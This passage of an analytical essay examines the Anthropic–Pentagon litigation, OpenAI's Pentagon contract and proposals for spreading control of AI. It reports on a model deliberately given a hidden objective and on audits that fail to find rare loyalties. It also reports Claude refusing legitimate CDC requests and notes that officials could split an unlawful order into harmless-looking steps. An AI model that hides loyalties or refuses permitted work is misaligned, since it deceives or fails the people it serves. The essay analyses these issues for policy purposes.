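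The courts disagree more seriously about motive. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for what it said in public. The appeals majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term. The courts were judging different actions, and a government could drop a supplier for a legitimate reason and then punish it for a bad one. But both labels rely heavily on Michael's memo, which mixes the two reasons.

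Neither ruling lets a supplier control what its customer does. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor, so even a complete victory would only protect Anthropic from punishment for refusing. Under the appeals ruling, a company that refuses can lose much more than the contract. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. Henderson warned that any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same treatment.

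### What has happened since

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

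Clearinghouse's case file *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, last updated in mid-November, lists the case as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three is a small number to base a prediction on.

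The label can have effects beyond its legal reach. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers have advised government contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Yet parts of the government still want the company's technology. Lin cited April news reports that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

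### Were Anthropic's limits clear enough?

Critics of Anthropic have a good point about the wording. "Mass surveillance of Americans" has no settled meaning. Suppose an analyst looking for a foreign spy searches purchased location data for every phone that has been near a naval base. The search covers thousands of sailors and their families, but the analyst wants only one person. It isn't obvious whether Anthropic's terms would allow it, and an officer in a hurry could not easily find out. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. This would have made the limit more flexible, but it would also have given a few executives a say in particular operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that this kind of arrangement creates.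 (Joel Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank close to the Trump administration.)

"Lawful" is not a clear limit either. The IRS thought it could lawfully give immigration officers people's addresses until the courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on purchases of location data. Under a contract that allows "all lawful uses," the customer's lawyers decide first what is lawful, and a court may correct them years later or never. A better contract would list examples of permitted and forbidden searches and name someone outside both organizations to settle disputes quickly.

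Anthropic also had no technical means to stop a forbidden use and couldn't directly see what the Pentagon was doing, so Lin's order describes its limits as "purely contractual." Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had never affected a government mission. That is weak evidence both that the exceptions were harmless and that the Pentagon had complied, since the company would usually have learned of a problem only if someone told it.

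### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI said it too opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But it accepted "all lawful purposes" as the basic rule, and the first excerpts it published mostly committed the Pentagon to following existing law.

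After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI announced stronger contract wording on March 2. The Pentagon agreed not to "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. This is close to what Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the system without a further change to the contract. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy."

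The word "intentionally" could allow a search that covers thousands of Americans while looking for someone else. The clause also begins by referring to existing law, so the Pentagon could argue that the clause forbids only what was already illegal. If the clause does forbid more, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a limit much like the one it had called intolerable from Anthropic. That would support Lin's view that the dispute was about more than contract terms.

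OpenAI may be better placed to notice violations. It said it would run its models in the cloud instead of handing them over, keep control of its own safety software, and involve engineers with security clearances. It could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was angry and runs a competing company.

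Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has published only parts of the contract. There is no public count of the requests its software has blocked, and no outside auditor has reported on whether the Pentagon keeps to the terms. The engineers who might see a violation work in secret, and their company would lose a valuable customer by objecting.

### Is a company's veto also concentrated control?

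A general answers to elected officials, who answer to voters and courts, but Amodei answers to none of them for his decisions about surveillance. The appeals court majority took this view, writing that the president and the defense secretary must balance the risks of military AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

This objection has a precedent. In 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to turn on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Musk said he did not want to be complicit in a major escalation of the war. He may have been right about the danger, but no public institution had given him the authority to make that decision.

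Anthropic had much less power over the Pentagon than Musk had over that operation. It stated its limits in advance, could not switch off a model the Pentagon had installed, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Refusing to take part in surveillance is also different from having the power to conduct it, because refusing gives a company no information about anyone and no way to punish them. The objection would be much stronger if the government depended on one company for all its AI.

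Defenders of company limits are right that several independent refusals are better than none, but a government needs only one supplier to agree. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If four companies could do a job and each independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is about 41 percent (0.8⁴). In practice the refusals would not be independent, because punishing one company warns the others.

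When companies refused such work in the past, it mostly went to other companies. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage expire after thousands of employees protested, and other companies took over the work. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft doesn't read its customers' files, so it learned of this from journalists. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit moved the data within days and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

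A company's refusal can still delay an order and draw public attention to it, even if the order goes ahead. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, and the public learned what the Pentagon had demanded. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket that Clearinghouse reproduces. The resignations in the Saturday Night Massacre similarly made Nixon's order more politically damaging without stopping it.

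### Ways to spread control

If one company's refusal isn't enough, the alternative is to make sure that nobody can use powerful AI alone. Forethought recommends several measures of this kind in its work on coups, and others come from writers on data rights. They would stop different people:

| Proposal | Whom it might stop | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for an AI company's own leaders | Chief executives and owners | Boards, staff and courts |
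| Audits for secret loyalties | Anyone who can tamper with a model's training | Outside experts with access to the model |
| Logging of senior people's AI use | Executives, agency chiefs and heads of government | Boards, inspectors general and legislatures |
| Several suppliers for government | An owner on whose model the government depends | Procurement officials |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Officials and executives who need AI to carry out their orders | Developers, through training |
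| Collective bargaining over data | Platform owners and data brokers | The people whose data it is, through an organization |

Some companies have set up checks on their leaders. Anthropic created a trust with the power to choose most of its board, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's board. But such checks can be weak, as OpenAI showed in November 2023. Its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board can restrain a chief executive only if enough employees and investors support it. Companies can also drop their own promises, as Google did in February 2025 with its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

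A more specific rule would bar any one person from changing a model's training or system prompt alone. In May 2025, after the "white genocide" episode, xAI promised to review prompt changes, but the process is internal and outsiders can't check it. Such a review would stop a rogue employee more reliably than an owner, who can fire the reviewer.

Researchers have tested audits for hidden goals on a small scale. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. An auditor looking for secret loyalties would therefore need access that companies rarely give outsiders. The test was easier than a real audit in one respect,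 because the teams knew something might be wrong with the model.

Random testing alone is unlikely to find a loyalty that a model rarely acts on. If the model acts on it in a fraction *p* of conversations, *n* random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does so in one conversation in a million, 100,000 tests would miss it about 90 percent of the time. Auditors would do better to test situations in which the person the model is loyal to has something to gain, such as a question about a lawsuit against the company's owner. No major developer appears to have published an outside audit that specifically tests its models for loyalty to its leaders.

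Logging is easier because the software already exists. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. This protects military secrets, but it also leaves the record of the customer's behavior with the customer. A stronger system would send a copy to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, and alert a legislative committee if someone switched the logging off. A president could still weaken this system by firing inspectors general. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. No government is known to log its leader's use of AI for outside review.

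In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Using several suppliers helps protect against a model that is secretly loyal to a particular person. Suppose each supplier's model has a 10 percent chance of having such a loyalty, and a sensitive action needs approval from two models made by different companies. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 1 percent, and even then they might not serve the same person. But having more suppliers also makes each company's refusal less effective, because the government can turn to another. A government that wants protection from AI companies should therefore buy from several, although this protects citizens from the government only if the suppliers set some of the same limits.

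AI companies could build shared limits into their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a published document that sets out how the model should behave, tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's equivalent document says that no one should use its models for mass surveillance. If a tax agency used such a model, the model might refuse an order to audit the president's critics. But Anthropic has said that some of its specialized models don't fully follow the constitution, and the public doesn't know exactly how government versions differ.

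Models also sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A wrong refusal in the middle of a battle could get people killed, which is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case. Requiring refusal might make more sense for slower decisions about identifiable people, such as whom to audit, deport or put on a watch list, where a human could review the refusal the same day.

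The rule would also miss many misuses. A model that refuses only unlawful orders would still search purchased location data, because agencies regard this as legal. It might also carry out an unlawful order if officials split the work into steps that look harmless, such as collecting names in one request and checking tax returns in another. And someone who controls an open-weight model can retrain it to obey such orders.

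All these measures leave the data where it is. Collective bargaining would give the people described in the data some control over who gets it. A single user who threatens to leave Meta has almost no leverage, but an organization representing 10 million users could demand that the company delete Muse's notes on people who don't use it, and ask all its members to disconnect their email if Meta refused. The EU has had rules for "data cooperatives" since 2023, though few of these cooperatives have much bargaining power. The clearest success so far came from an ordinary union, when Hollywood's actors went on strike in 2023 and won the right to consent and payment when studios make digital replicas of them.

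App users would find it harder than actors to withdraw together, because they are strangers to one another and many would not notice a call to leave. A company could also still infer a good deal about people who left from the data of relatives who stayed. Bargaining would have little effect on a tax agency or the police, because people can't withhold records that the law requires them to provide. Withdrawing data from brokers has become easier in California, where since 2026 residents have been able to use one state website to tell every registered data broker to delete their records. The state can fine brokers that don't comply. This doesn't require millions of people to act at once, and once a broker has deleted the records, it can't sell them to a government agency.
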